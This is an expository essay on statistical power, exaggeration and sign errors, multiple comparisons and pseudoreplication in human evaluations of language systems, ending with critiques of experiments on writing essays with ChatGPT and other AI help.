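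Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, explain how to calculate these risks for any study. The researchers choose a plausible true effect D from evidence outside the study and take the standard error s from the study itself. They then consider what would happen if they repeated the study many times. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by D. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign is

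Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / [Φ(−1.96 − D/s) + 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)]

At 80% power, statistically significant estimates are only 12% too large on average and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%. Many subgroup comparisons have power this low.

Gelman and Carlin discuss the study of ovulation and politics that Gelman and Loken also criticised. It reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Support for Barack Obama had varied by only 7 points during the 2012 campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. On that assumption, the study had a power of 6%, significant estimates would be almost ten times the true size on average, and about a quarter of them would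 have the wrong sign.

Human evaluations of language systems have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimates the power of typical rating studies and gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a significant result in favor of the better system requires at least 18 to choose it, so every study of that size that detects the preference overestimates it, at 72% or more.

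Lakens and colleagues question the usefulness of these calculations in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*. They argue that the critical effect size, or an estimate corrected for selection, is a better warning about exaggeration. They recommend testing against the smallest effect that matters instead of worrying about errors of sign. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025) also objects that Gelman recommends the calculations to others but rarely uses them himself. Gelman replied, in a response Lakens printed below the post, that the calculations show what goes wrong when researchers select results by significance, which he rarely does in his own work.

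For small evaluations, it seems better to start with the critical effect size, because it does not require a guess about the true effect. If readers know that the gap between experienced and inexperienced users had to be at least 17 points to be significant, they can judge whether a gap that large is believable. The exaggeration ratio does require a guess, so it is useful when earlier studies give a reasonable idea of the true effect, but basing the guess on the study's own estimate would be circular.

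### Prompts, raters and genres

Having everyone write in every genre improves precision only if the texts represent their genres. Suppose all the short stories in the invented study come from one prompt and all the news reports from another. Version B may do well on that story prompt without being better at short stories in general.

Suppose version B's average advantage is the same for stories and news reports, but varies between prompts within each genre with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one prompt per genre, the true difference in B's advantage between the two prompts has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, however many people take part. A test that ignores this variation between prompts would find a significant genre difference in about 18% of studies with 24 people and about 71% of studies with 500. False positives are more common in the larger studies because they measure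 the difference between the two prompts more precisely, and the researchers then attribute that difference to the genres.

Psychologists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a paper by Herb Clark, though *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the argument back to Coleman in 1964. To avoid it, researchers have to treat the items as a sample, just as they treat the people. In simulated experiments with words and sentences, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) found that tests which allow for variation in only the people or only the items can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Yarkoni writes in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists routinely model differences between people but seldom do the same for stimuli or tasks, even when they clearly mean to generalise beyond the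 ones they used.

Giving both versions the same prompts cancels differences in difficulty between prompts, but not differences in how much version B helps from prompt to prompt. With eight prompts per genre, the 5.7 points would fall to 2.0, and the researchers could estimate the variation between prompts and include it in the standard error. Neither step is needed when the tested prompts are the only ones of interest, such as when a company wants to know which version is better for the two forms its staff fill in every day.

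Repeated ratings by one person, like several texts by one writer, are not independent. Suppose four people judge pairs of short stories, one written with each version, and another four judge pairs of news reports. Each person makes 60 choices, which gives 240 choices per genre. If choices by the same rater correlate at 0.2, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent choices by a factor of

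1 + (60 − 1) × 0.2 = 12.8

The 240 choices are then worth about as much as 19 choices by 19 different people. If there is no real difference between the genres, a researcher who treats all the choices as independent will still find a significant one more than half the time. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. With four raters per genre, the researcher should average each rater's choices and compare the four averages for one genre with the four for the other. Having all eight raters judge both genres would be better still, because each rater's general liking for version B would then cancel out.

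The mix of genres can also differ between conditions. If participants choose what to write, those using version B might produce nine stories and three news reports, while those using version A produce three stories and nine news reports. Suppose raters give stories 8 points more than news reports, whichever version the writer used. Version B will then look 4 points better overall even if it has no effect. Comparing the versions within each genre removes this bias, but each comparison is then between nine texts and three, with a standard error of about 8 points. If all the stories came from version B and all the news reports from version A, no analysis could separate the effect of genre from the effect of version.

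Letting people choose their genre causes a further problem if they choose after trying the assistant. Version B might encourage weak writers to attempt a story when they would otherwise have written a news report. The people who wrote stories with version B would then be weaker writers, on average, than those who wrote stories with version A, even though the researchers had assigned the versions at random. To prevent this, the researchers have to assign the genres or have everyone write in all of them.

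## What simulations and surveys of published evaluations show

The power figures so far come from an invented study with a standard deviation chosen for convenience. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have done similar calculations with real ratings. They take datasets in which several people rated the same outputs and estimate how much the ratings vary between people and between items. They then calculate power by using those estimates to simulate many studies of two systems that differ by a known amount.

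### The power of typical rating studies

To find out what a typical study looks like, Card and colleagues reviewed papers in which people rated outputs on a scale, all from a leading 2019 conference. They found 117 comparisons between a new system and its strongest rival, in 41 papers. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and most used three ratings per item.

A study with three raters and 100 items has little power. With the variation in most of the datasets that Card and colleagues used, it reaches 80% power only if the true difference is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a full point on a six-point scale. Even where ratings varied less, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

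If small studies exaggerate differences and mostly significant results are published, small studies should report larger differences than big ones. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency in that direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

Their simulation treated ratings as ordinary numbers, which may make the picture too rosy. A rating scale puts answers in order without fixing the distances between them. The step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" may be larger or smaller than the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent", but anyone who averages the numbers 1 to 6 treats the two as equal. An ordinal model instead assumes that a rater forms an impression somewhere on a continuous scale and reports the category it falls into. If μ is the average impression of an item and the τs are the boundaries between categories, the probability of rating i is

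Φ(τᵢ − μ) − Φ(τᵢ₋₁ − μ)

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier. The model estimates the boundaries and the difference between the systems together, and allows for raters who are generous and items that are easy.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated 100 experiments for each combination of 3 or 10 ratings per item, 50, 100 or 500 items, and four sizes of difference. The ordinal model had more power than the usual linear model throughout, and with 50 items it did about as well as the linear model with 100. They generated the ratings from an ordinal model, which favors that model, though real ratings are ordinal too. With 100 runs, each power estimate can also be off by up to 10 percentage points. Still, changing the analysis requires no extra ratings, whereas doubling the number of items does.

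Howcroft and Rieser also estimated the difference between real systems, which in 9 of 12 cases was less than three quarters of a step on the scale. A study with 100 items and three ratings per item would need an ordinal model to have 80% power to detect a difference of three quarters of a step, unless the ratings varied unusually little.

Raters agree more when they are asked a narrower question. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people check which of a list of short facts appeared in a summary, instead of asking how good the summary was. Similar systems were still hard to tell apart. The researchers grouped pairs of systems by the difference in their automatic scores, which measured the share of words in a reference summary that also appeared in the system's summary. For systems 1 to 2 percentage points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 summaries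 and 0.50 with 500. Studies with the usual 50 to 100 summaries reached 0.80 only when the systems differed by more than 5 points.

If the true difference were the same for every pair, going from 100 summaries to 500 should have raised the power from 0.20 to about 0.70. It probably rose less because the automatic score is a rough proxy and some pairs hardly differed in the facts people found.

Dividing the items lowers power further. If a comparison over 100 summaries has a power of 0.20, a test for the same difference within either half has a power of about 0.12. A test of whether the halves differ by that amount has a power of about 0.09.

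Collecting more ratings gives only limited help. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems that Microsoft had run over two years, with about 600 ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For translation from English to German, only differences above about 3.5 points were reliably significant, and the median difference was 0.7 points. They estimate that getting a significant result in half of the comparisons would take at least twice as many ratings. Techniques for reducing noise helped only about as much as collecting 20% more ratings.

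Wei and colleagues had more success with planned early stopping, in which researchers test at a few preset points and stop once the answer is clear. It needed 18% fewer ratings for the same power. Unlike the stopping rules that inflated false positives in the earlier simulations, this method fixes the number of tests beforehand and uses thresholds that account for it.

All these simulations used systems that are now obsolete, but their power estimates are still useful because power depends on how much raters vary and how much the systems differ, and developers still compare similar systems. The estimates apply less well to studies in which people use a system to do a task, because performance varies between people for different reasons than ratings do. Those studies need their own estimates.

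### More items, more ratings or more raters

A researcher who can collect only 300 ratings has to choose between more items, more ratings per item and more raters. Advice published since 2024 looks contradictory at first.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for machine translation with a fixed number of ratings, rating each of n documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Only three ratings per item were available for the comparison, so it doesn't show whether the same holds with ten or twenty.

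In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated tests of which of two models comes closer to human judgements, such as how offensive people find a tweet. When they scored each model by its average distance from the human ratings, five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and even with 1,000 items they needed at least 25 ratings per item. When they instead counted only the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

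The two studies measure different things. If researchers want an average score for each system, the noise in single ratings cancels out over many items, so there is little reason to rate an item twice. But noise in an item's human rating tends to increase a distance, because a distance can't be negative, and only more ratings of the same item reduce this effect.

Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, each person had rated a batch of 20 online comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy between two models rose from 500 to 2,500. Planning a study as if such ratings were independent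 is a form of pseudoreplication.

The researchers also used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy between the models was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. When the difference between the models was smaller, it was significant at 25,000 ratings if they ignored who had given each rating, but still not significant at 50,000 if they accounted for it. The researchers created these differences by randomly altering some of one model's answers, so the totals aren't targets for other studies. The useful finding is that accounting for who gave each rating weakened the evidence of a difference.

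A simple formula shows why the number of raters matters so much. Suppose each rater scores both versions of a system on the same items, and let a, b and c be standard deviations: a for how much version B's advantage varies between raters, b for how much it varies between items, and c for the remaining noise. With R raters, N different items and T scored pairs in total, the variance of the average advantage is roughly

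a²/R + b²/N + c²/T

The table is based on 300 scored pairs and assumed values of a = 6, b = 10 and c = 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Raters | Different items | Items per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100, the same for everyone | 3.8 |
| 3 | 300 | 100, different for everyone | 3.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 10, the same for everyone | 3.5 |
| 30 | 300 | 10, different for everyone | 1.7 |

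With three raters, tripling the number of items barely reduces the standard error, because the researchers still have the opinions of only three people. Having thirty raters judge the same ten items helps little more. The standard error falls by half only when there are many raters and many items. These numbers depend on the values of a, b and c, which a pilot study can roughly estimate.

A stable ranking of systems can require many raters and sentences. For speech synthesis in Indian languages, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters. With 200 raters, it took about 500 sentences for three systems and about 1,000 for five or seven. Stable here means a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from all the data, which with seven systems allows one pair of neighbours to swap places. This is a generous test, since each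 smaller sample is part of the full data, and the confidence intervals around the systems' scores were still fairly wide. These numbers are also for one overall ranking. An equally stable ranking for each age group of listeners would need roughly that many raters in each group.

### What researchers report

Most published evaluations are far smaller. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) covers 89 papers from 2018, 51 from a conference on text generation and 38 from the translation, summarisation, question answering and generation tracks of ACL, the main NLP conference. The median was four raters and 100 items among papers that reported these numbers. Only 55% of all the papers stated how many people took part.

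A third of the papers surveyed by van der Lee and colleagues reported a statistical test of their human evaluation, and 19% stated a hypothesis or research question. Van der Lee and colleagues also write that researchers in the field do not systematically correct for multiple comparisons, but they give no count. Their survey is good evidence of small samples and missing tests, but weaker evidence about corrections. A paper without tests has no p-values to correct, but its readers will still make multiple comparisons when they look for the highest number in each column.

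*Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025), a blog post by Yom-Tov, counts corrections for multiple comparisons in papers from that year's SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, the study of search systems. Of the 64 papers Yom-Tov looked at, 63 compared some measure several times. Of those 63, 25 (40%) used significance tests, and two of the 25 (8%) corrected for the number of tests.

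The count is rough. Yom-Tov doesn't explain how he chose the 64 papers, and counted a paper as needing tests only if it had a table with many comparable numbers. With two papers out of 25, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The count also isn't limited to human evaluations, and many search experiments score systems automatically. (The post defines a hypothesis test as computing the probability of the null hypothesis given the data, which is the misreading of p-values described earlier. That doesn't affect the count, but it does suggest how easily the mistake slips in.)

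Yom-Tov also checked papers from CHIIR, a conference on how people search for and use information. Some of them reported p-values in enough detail to estimate the effect of a correction for multiple comparisons. In that small sample, 45% of the significant results would have stayed significant under the simplest correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A result that fails this strict correction may still be true, so the 45% figure is a poor measure of how many of the findings are right.

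Researchers have long warned one another about these problems. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation in NLP and machine learning, published between 1981 and 2024, and sorts their complaints into 22 kinds, including uncorrected comparisons and low power. A review of complaints can't measure how common these problems are, but it does show that researchers have little excuse for not knowing about them.

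### Repeating published human evaluations

Surveys rely on what papers report, which is sometimes wrong. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, describe preparations to repeat published evaluations in 20 laboratories. They systematically searched papers from 2018 to 2022 in ACL proceedings and a leading NLP journal, then asked the papers' authors for the materials needed to repeat the evaluations. Only 13% were willing and able to supply them. The project's first phase covered six experiments from five papers, and all six experiments had at least one flaw.

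The flaws varied in seriousness. In one experiment, raters marked the errors in each text, but the analysis code kept only the last error in every sentence, so the totals were wrong. One paper reported 50 items for each of two types when there were 25 of each. Another included workers' identification codes in its public data, which is an ethical problem but doesn't affect the results. A script in one repository would have shown raters one system's output twice and another's not at all, though its authors said they introduced the mistake after the experiment, while documenting their code.

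Most of these flaws, such as miscounts, are unrelated to multiple comparisons, and correcting for those comparisons would not fix them. But three of the six experiments had excluded people or ratings inappropriately, which can bias a result as easily as choosing subgroups after seeing the data. Some researchers dropped participants whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, without recording a rule for doing so. In another case, the researchers kept only the ratings of the person they considered most experienced.

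In a seventh experiment, the researchers collected four ratings of each item and dropped any that lay more than one median absolute deviation (a measure of typical spread) from the median. The usual cut-off is three. Dropping these ratings made the raters appear to agree far more than they did. Thomson and colleagues question whether it makes sense to look for outliers among four numbers at all.

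All six experiments had flaws, but six is a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate of flawed experiments of just over half. The draw was not random, because it included only experiments whose authors had kept their materials and agreed to share them. Thomson and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that the other experiments have fewer flaws. That seems right, because careless researchers are less likely to be able to find their data five years later.

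### Subgroup claims in medicine

These simulations and surveys don't show whether a particular subgroup claim is true. That requires testing the claim on new people. Medicine has a long history of subgroup analysis, so medical researchers have been able to check whether later studies confirmed such claims.

Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims*, examined 117 claims in the abstracts of randomised trials that a treatment worked differently in different groups of patients. A significant interaction test supported only 46 of the claims. Researchers had later tried to corroborate 5 of those 46, and none of the attempts produced a significant interaction.

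The study's best-remembered finding, that none of the retested claims held up, rests on five cases. Five failures in a row would not be very surprising even if nearly half of such claims were true and detectable. The follow-up trials may also have been too small to detect interactions, which require large samples. A firmer finding is that 71 of the 117 claims lacked a significant interaction in the original trial. Nobody had tried to replicate 41 of the 46 that had one.

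A review of trials of drugs for pulmonary hypertension, *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* (2022), found a similar gap. Eleven trials claimed a subgroup effect, but only three reported the results of an interaction test. Five of the eleven had missed their main goal and four had reached it. This fits the suspicion that researchers turn to subgroups when the overall result disappoints, but the numbers are too small to prove it.

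Even trials published in leading medical journals often analyze subgroups without appropriate methods. Gabler, Duan and colleagues examined a random sample of 437 trials from five such journals. Of the 270 that reported subgroup analyses, 185 used appropriate methods. The share using appropriate methods fell from 77% in 2007 to 63% in 2013–2014. It was 70% for trials with a biostatistician among the authors and 65% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

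Medical trials often have hundreds or thousands of patients, a registered protocol and a single main outcome. A study of a few dozen people with four rating scales has none of these advantages, which is a reason to trust its subgroup claims less. But the effect of an AI system may vary more between people than the effect of a drug does. If so, a larger share of the significant interactions will be true, though that share cannot be estimated from medical data.

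### Replication and reanalysis in the social sciences

Social science studies are closer to human evaluations, because their participants perform tasks and answer questions. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the most common standard, a significant result in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

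The sample sizes help explain the drop. The median original study had 206 participants, and at that size a correlation has to be at least 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, such a study has a power of about 30%, and every significant result it produces overestimates the true correlation. With 24 people, a correlation would have to reach 0.40 to be significant.

Some decline was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results to replicate, and such results are more likely than others to be overestimates. The 49% rate depends on the definition of success, and it ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. The project drew its papers at random, but which ones it could repeat depended on cost and on finding willing researchers.

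These figures cover all kinds of findings, including subgroup claims. The older count of replicated interactions, discussed earlier, suggests that subgroup claims replicate less often than average.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a companion study of how much results depend on who analyses the data. For each of 100 papers, Aczel and colleagues had at least five independent analysts answer the original question with the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and 57% came within 0.2. The conclusions were more stable, with 74% of the analysts agreeing with the original paper, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

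These reanalyses show how results vary with the analytic choices that the term "garden of forking paths" describes. Reanalysis requires data, however, and the same research programme found data for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Researchers who share their data may be more careful than those who don't, in which case the typical paper is less robust than these 100.

The choice of analysis probably matters more in a small human evaluation. Leaving out one participant can shift an average noticeably when there are 24, but rarely when there are 206. But randomly assigning people to two versions of a system leaves researchers fewer decisions than they face in much of social science, where they often have to choose which background variables to adjust for. So a simple comparison of two group averages may well be more robust than the findings in Aczel's sample. That advantage shrinks once researchers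 divide people by experience, because they have to decide what counts as experienced.

Neither 49% nor the failure of all five medical claims can be taken as the chance that a given finding about an AI system will hold up. AI systems also change, so if a second study of a writing assistant finds no benefit for novices, the first result may have been luck, or the developer may have released a new version in the meantime. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they record the exact version and can still get access to it. If they can, and the task is short, repeating the comparison with new novices and experts may take a few weeks, much less time than a cardiologist needs to repeat a trial.

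## Essay-writing experiments divided by tool, topic and genre

Some findings from an experiment can have less evidence than others because they rest on a handful of participants rather than all of them. One example is probably the best-known experiment on writing with AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether people who write essays with ChatGPT think less about them and remember less of them. The paper started a lively debate, but *PAUSE*, a September 2026 paper describing a self-reflection tool for people who rely on AI, still cited it as a preprint.

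### Three tools and four sessions

Fifty-four people took part in three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions and wrote one essay in each, choosing from three prompts offered in that session. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and nine who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The experiment took four months.

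While people wrote, the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. From these recordings they estimated connectivity, or how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another a moment later. They also compared the wording of the essays, had teachers and an AI judge score them, and asked the writers in interviews whether the essay felt like their own and whether they could quote from it.

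Brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them. In the fourth session, people who stopped using ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands (ranges of brain-wave speed), while those who started using it remembered more of their essays. Kosmyna and colleagues call these drawbacks "potential", but they also write that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", and the paper's subtitle refers to an accumulation of cognitive debt.

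The EEG data allow 11,904 comparisons between tool groups, even without separating the sessions. The headset had 32 electrodes, which make 32 × 31 = 992 connections if direction counts, and each connection can be tested for three pairs of tool groups in each of four frequency bands. If the tools made no difference, testing every comparison at 0.05 would give about 595 significant results on average. Kosmyna and colleagues say they adjusted their significance markers to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

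### How well the criticisms hold up

In a commentary on the preprint, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the dataset but argue that the sample is too small for the number of comparisons. They point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance (tests of whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain) without saying how they selected them. The researchers may have selected nothing and run one analysis for each directed electrode pair, since there are just under 1,000 pairs. If so, they should have stated this in the preprint rather than leaving readers to work it out.

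Stanković and colleagues are partly right to criticize the preprint's correction for multiple comparisons. The preprint doesn't define the family of tests, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers adjusted separately within each frequency band and each pair of groups or across all of them at once, which isn't the same. But Stanković and colleagues doubt that the correction was consistent because the preprint compares p-values only with 0.05, and that is the correct threshold if the p-values had already been adjusted for the false discovery rate.

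Stanković and colleagues also object to the preprint's use of the word "connection". In the preprint, a significant connection is a pair of electrodes whose coupling is significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them doesn't necessarily have weaker connectivity overall. By their count, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the unaided group in the beta band. Such counts are also less reliable than they appear, because all the connections are measured in the same few dozen participants. One person with unusually strong signals affects hundreds of pairs at once, so any false positives will tend to cluster.

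The commentary's best-known number is its estimate that the study needed about 159 participants. This comes from a standard power calculation for three groups measured four times, with a power of 95% and an effect size of f = 0.25, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of scores within groups. An f of 0.25 is medium by convention, and would arise if one group's average were about half a standard deviation from the other two.

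Some of these inputs are debatable. At the usual 80% power, the same calculation gives about 100 people. But only a third of the participants had a fourth measurement, and with three measurements each, 95% power requires about 170 people. With 54 people and three sessions, the power to detect f = 0.25 is only about 50%. To reach 80%, one group would have to differ from the others by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

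The bigger problem is that the assumed effect size of 0.25 is a convention rather than an estimate from EEG or essay data. It is too small for the quoting results, where the difference between groups was huge. For the EEG results, 159 people may well be too few, because the calculation assumes a single test at 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests (a threshold of 0.05/1,000), 159 people would give only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the same effect. Controlling the false discovery rate is usually less strict. The calculation therefore supports the general complaint that the sample was too small, but 159 is a poor target for a repeat of the study.

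Several other criticisms concern inconsistencies in the preprint. One chart shows results for people who switched from no tools to a search engine, though nobody in the study did that. The results section reports that those who gave up ChatGPT quoted more accurately in the fourth session, while the discussion and abstract report the opposite. The discussion also reports higher satisfaction in the unaided group, although its ratings started below those of the other groups and never reached those of the search engine group.

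Fifty-five people finished the experiment, and the preprint analyses 54 of them. The stated reason is to distribute participants evenly across three groups, but the preprint doesn't explain how the researchers chose whom to leave out. With 18 people per group, leaving out one person is unlikely to overturn a large difference but could easily shift a borderline one.

### Which findings depend on small splits

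Group sizes vary a great deal from finding to finding. The table shows how far apart two averages must be for the difference to be significant in a single uncorrected test.

| Comparison | Size of each group | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools in one session | 18 people | 0.7 standard deviations |
| The two directions of switching | 9 people | 1.0 standard deviations |
| Two tools on one topic | 3 essays | 2.3 standard deviations |

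The difference in quoting appears without dividing the groups further by topic or genre. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of the 18 people in each of the other groups. An exact test comparing the ChatGPT group with either of the others gives a p-value of about 0.00003, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests.

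Poor recall is less clear evidence about thinking. People who paste in a sentence didn't compose it, so it isn't very surprising that they can't recite it. Stanković and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and therefore harder to recall, and that understanding the argument would be a better measure than reciting a line. The interviewers asked people about their arguments, but the preprint doesn't report the answers.

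The commentary notes that the search engine and unaided groups did not differ in quoting (p = 1) and mistakenly calls this a null effect. Each group had two failures out of 18, which is compatible with a true gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

The ownership result also comes from comparing whole groups. Stanković and colleagues point out that the preprint reports some interview answers for only a subset of participants, and that people may be accurately describing how much of the essay they wrote. Neither point gives much reason to doubt that ChatGPT users felt less ownership, and the two studies below also link AI help with lower ownership.

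The connectivity results also use all the participants, so they avoid the problem of small subgroups. But they depend on which tests the researchers grouped together when correcting for multiple comparisons, and on how they counted connections. The general pattern may therefore be real, but the detailed maps of which brain regions were connected are much less trustworthy.

The comparisons by topic are weak. Fifty-four people wrote three essays each, and the 162 essays were split among nine topics and three tools, an average of six per combination. People chose their own topics, so the numbers were uneven, and Stanković and colleagues found charts based on two to four essays per group. Combining topics would give larger groups, but essays on the same topic share vocabulary, so a difference in wording between tools could partly reflect which topics each group preferred.

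The phrase "cognitive debt" mostly refers to lasting effects, which are the least well supported of the main findings. Differences in quoting or connectivity while people use ChatGPT show only what happens during that essay. Only the fourth session tested whether any effect persisted without the tool, with nine people. They were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, on prompts they had seen before, and no comparison group kept its tool while also writing on a familiar prompt. It is therefore hard to separate a lasting effect of ChatGPT from the effects of practice and familiarity.

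Other papers tend to omit this distinction when they cite the study. *PAUSE* gives the sample size as 54 and lists "lingering effects" among the findings, although that finding is based on the nine people who stopped using ChatGPT.

### One genre for each kind of help

Kosmyna and colleagues at least gave all three groups the same prompts. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had a much larger sample (176 people) but tested each kind of AI help on a different genre. Everyone wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona presented as a style and tone coach. In both assisted tasks, writers had to request each suggestion, which was at most one sentence long.

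Half the participants also received suggestions tailored to a sample of their own writing. The order of the three tasks varied from person to person.

Ownership ratings on a 7-point scale were about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. People reported about 0.9 points less mental effort with AI. Text quality was similar overall, though slightly lower with the generic suggestions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI help reduces ownership and that coaching by a persona does not prevent this.

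Neither conclusion follows from these comparisons alone. The drop for the proposal is the sum of two things:

drop = (effect of writing a proposal instead of an email) + (effect of generic suggestions)

The data show only the combined effect of tool and genre. Suppose people feel 0.6 points less ownership of a proposal than of an email even when they write both alone, perhaps because a proposal follows a formula. Then the suggestions reduced ownership by only 0.4 points. People might also feel 0.5 points more ownership of a cover letter than of an email, because it is about their own lives. In that case, Emma's help would have reduced ownership by 1.35 points, much more than the generic suggestions did, although Emma looks slightly better in the raw figures.

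Varying the order of the tasks doesn't separate the effect of the genre from the effect of the suggestions, because people always wrote the proposal with generic suggestions. A larger sample would only measure the combined effect more precisely. Comparisons of effort and quality have the same problem, since a proposal may be harder to write well than an email.

Zhang and colleagues defend this design by arguing that different genres call for different kinds of help in practice, with coaching suited to a cover letter and continuations suited to a proposal. That defence would be fair if the question were how people feel about each combination of genre and help, but it doesn't justify using an email as the baseline for the other two. They also say that they focus on comparisons within genres, but each genre had only one kind of help, so the comparison between assisted and unassisted writing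 has to cross genres.

Personalisation, by contrast, varied between people within the same genre. Those with tailored suggestions felt about 0.43 points more ownership and used about 5 percentage points more of the suggested text. With 88 people in each group, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations is enough for significance, so this comparison also has far more statistical power than any in the EEG study.

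The claim that personalisation "partially" restored ownership relies on the confounded figures, because it compares the gain of 0.43 with the losses of 0.85 and 1.0. If the AI caused only 0.4 points of the loss, personalisation restored all of that loss. The question of whether personalisation matters more in writing with a clear audience has a similar problem. If the benefit had been larger for cover letters than for proposals, the cause could have been either the genre or Emma.

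The researchers could have answered the main question with the same 176 people by splitting them into three groups of about 59 and rotating the kinds of help. For the email, one group would have had no AI, another generic suggestions and the third Emma, and the groups would have switched kinds of help for each of the other two genres. Everyone would still have written three texts, but the researchers could have separated the effect of each kind of help from the effect of the genre.

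Genre probably doesn't explain the whole drop in ownership. Kosmyna and colleagues found the same pattern with tools that didn't have separate genres, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work with the same result. A designer choosing between kinds of help would want to know how much each one reduces ownership, but that is still unknown.

### Groups formed from behaviour

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided who got which kind of help. For *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) let 77 university students use ChatGPT however they liked while writing an essay. They recorded every keystroke and grouped the students afterwards by what they had done.

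They calculated two shares for each student. The first is the share of words in the final essay that the student had typed rather than pasted from ChatGPT. It has an obvious weakness, since students who write a full draft and replace it with ChatGPT's polished version score zero. The second share therefore covers the whole process:

(words typed + own words deleted + ChatGPT's words deleted) ÷ (the same three + words pasted from ChatGPT)

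If a student types 300 words, deletes them all and pastes in a 320-word rewrite, the first share is 0 but the second is 600/920, or 65%. For a student who only pastes, both shares are 0.

Jelson and colleagues then used k-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is close to their group's average. Two common criteria suggested four groups.

| Group | Students | Own words in the final essay | Own share of the editing |
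|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 98% | 95% |
| Collaborators | 15 | 53% | 62% |
| Drafters | 11 | 9% | 64% |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 1% | 6% |

It would be a mistake to test whether the groups differ on these two shares. The algorithm puts similar students together, so the groups will differ even if there are no natural types of writer. If you split 77 random numbers from a single bell curve at the median, the upper half's average will typically exceed the lower half's by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is more than 11 standard errors. The p-value is practically zero, but only because of how the numbers were split. An ordinary p-value assumes that group membership doesn't depend on the numbers being compared, but here those numbers alone determine it.

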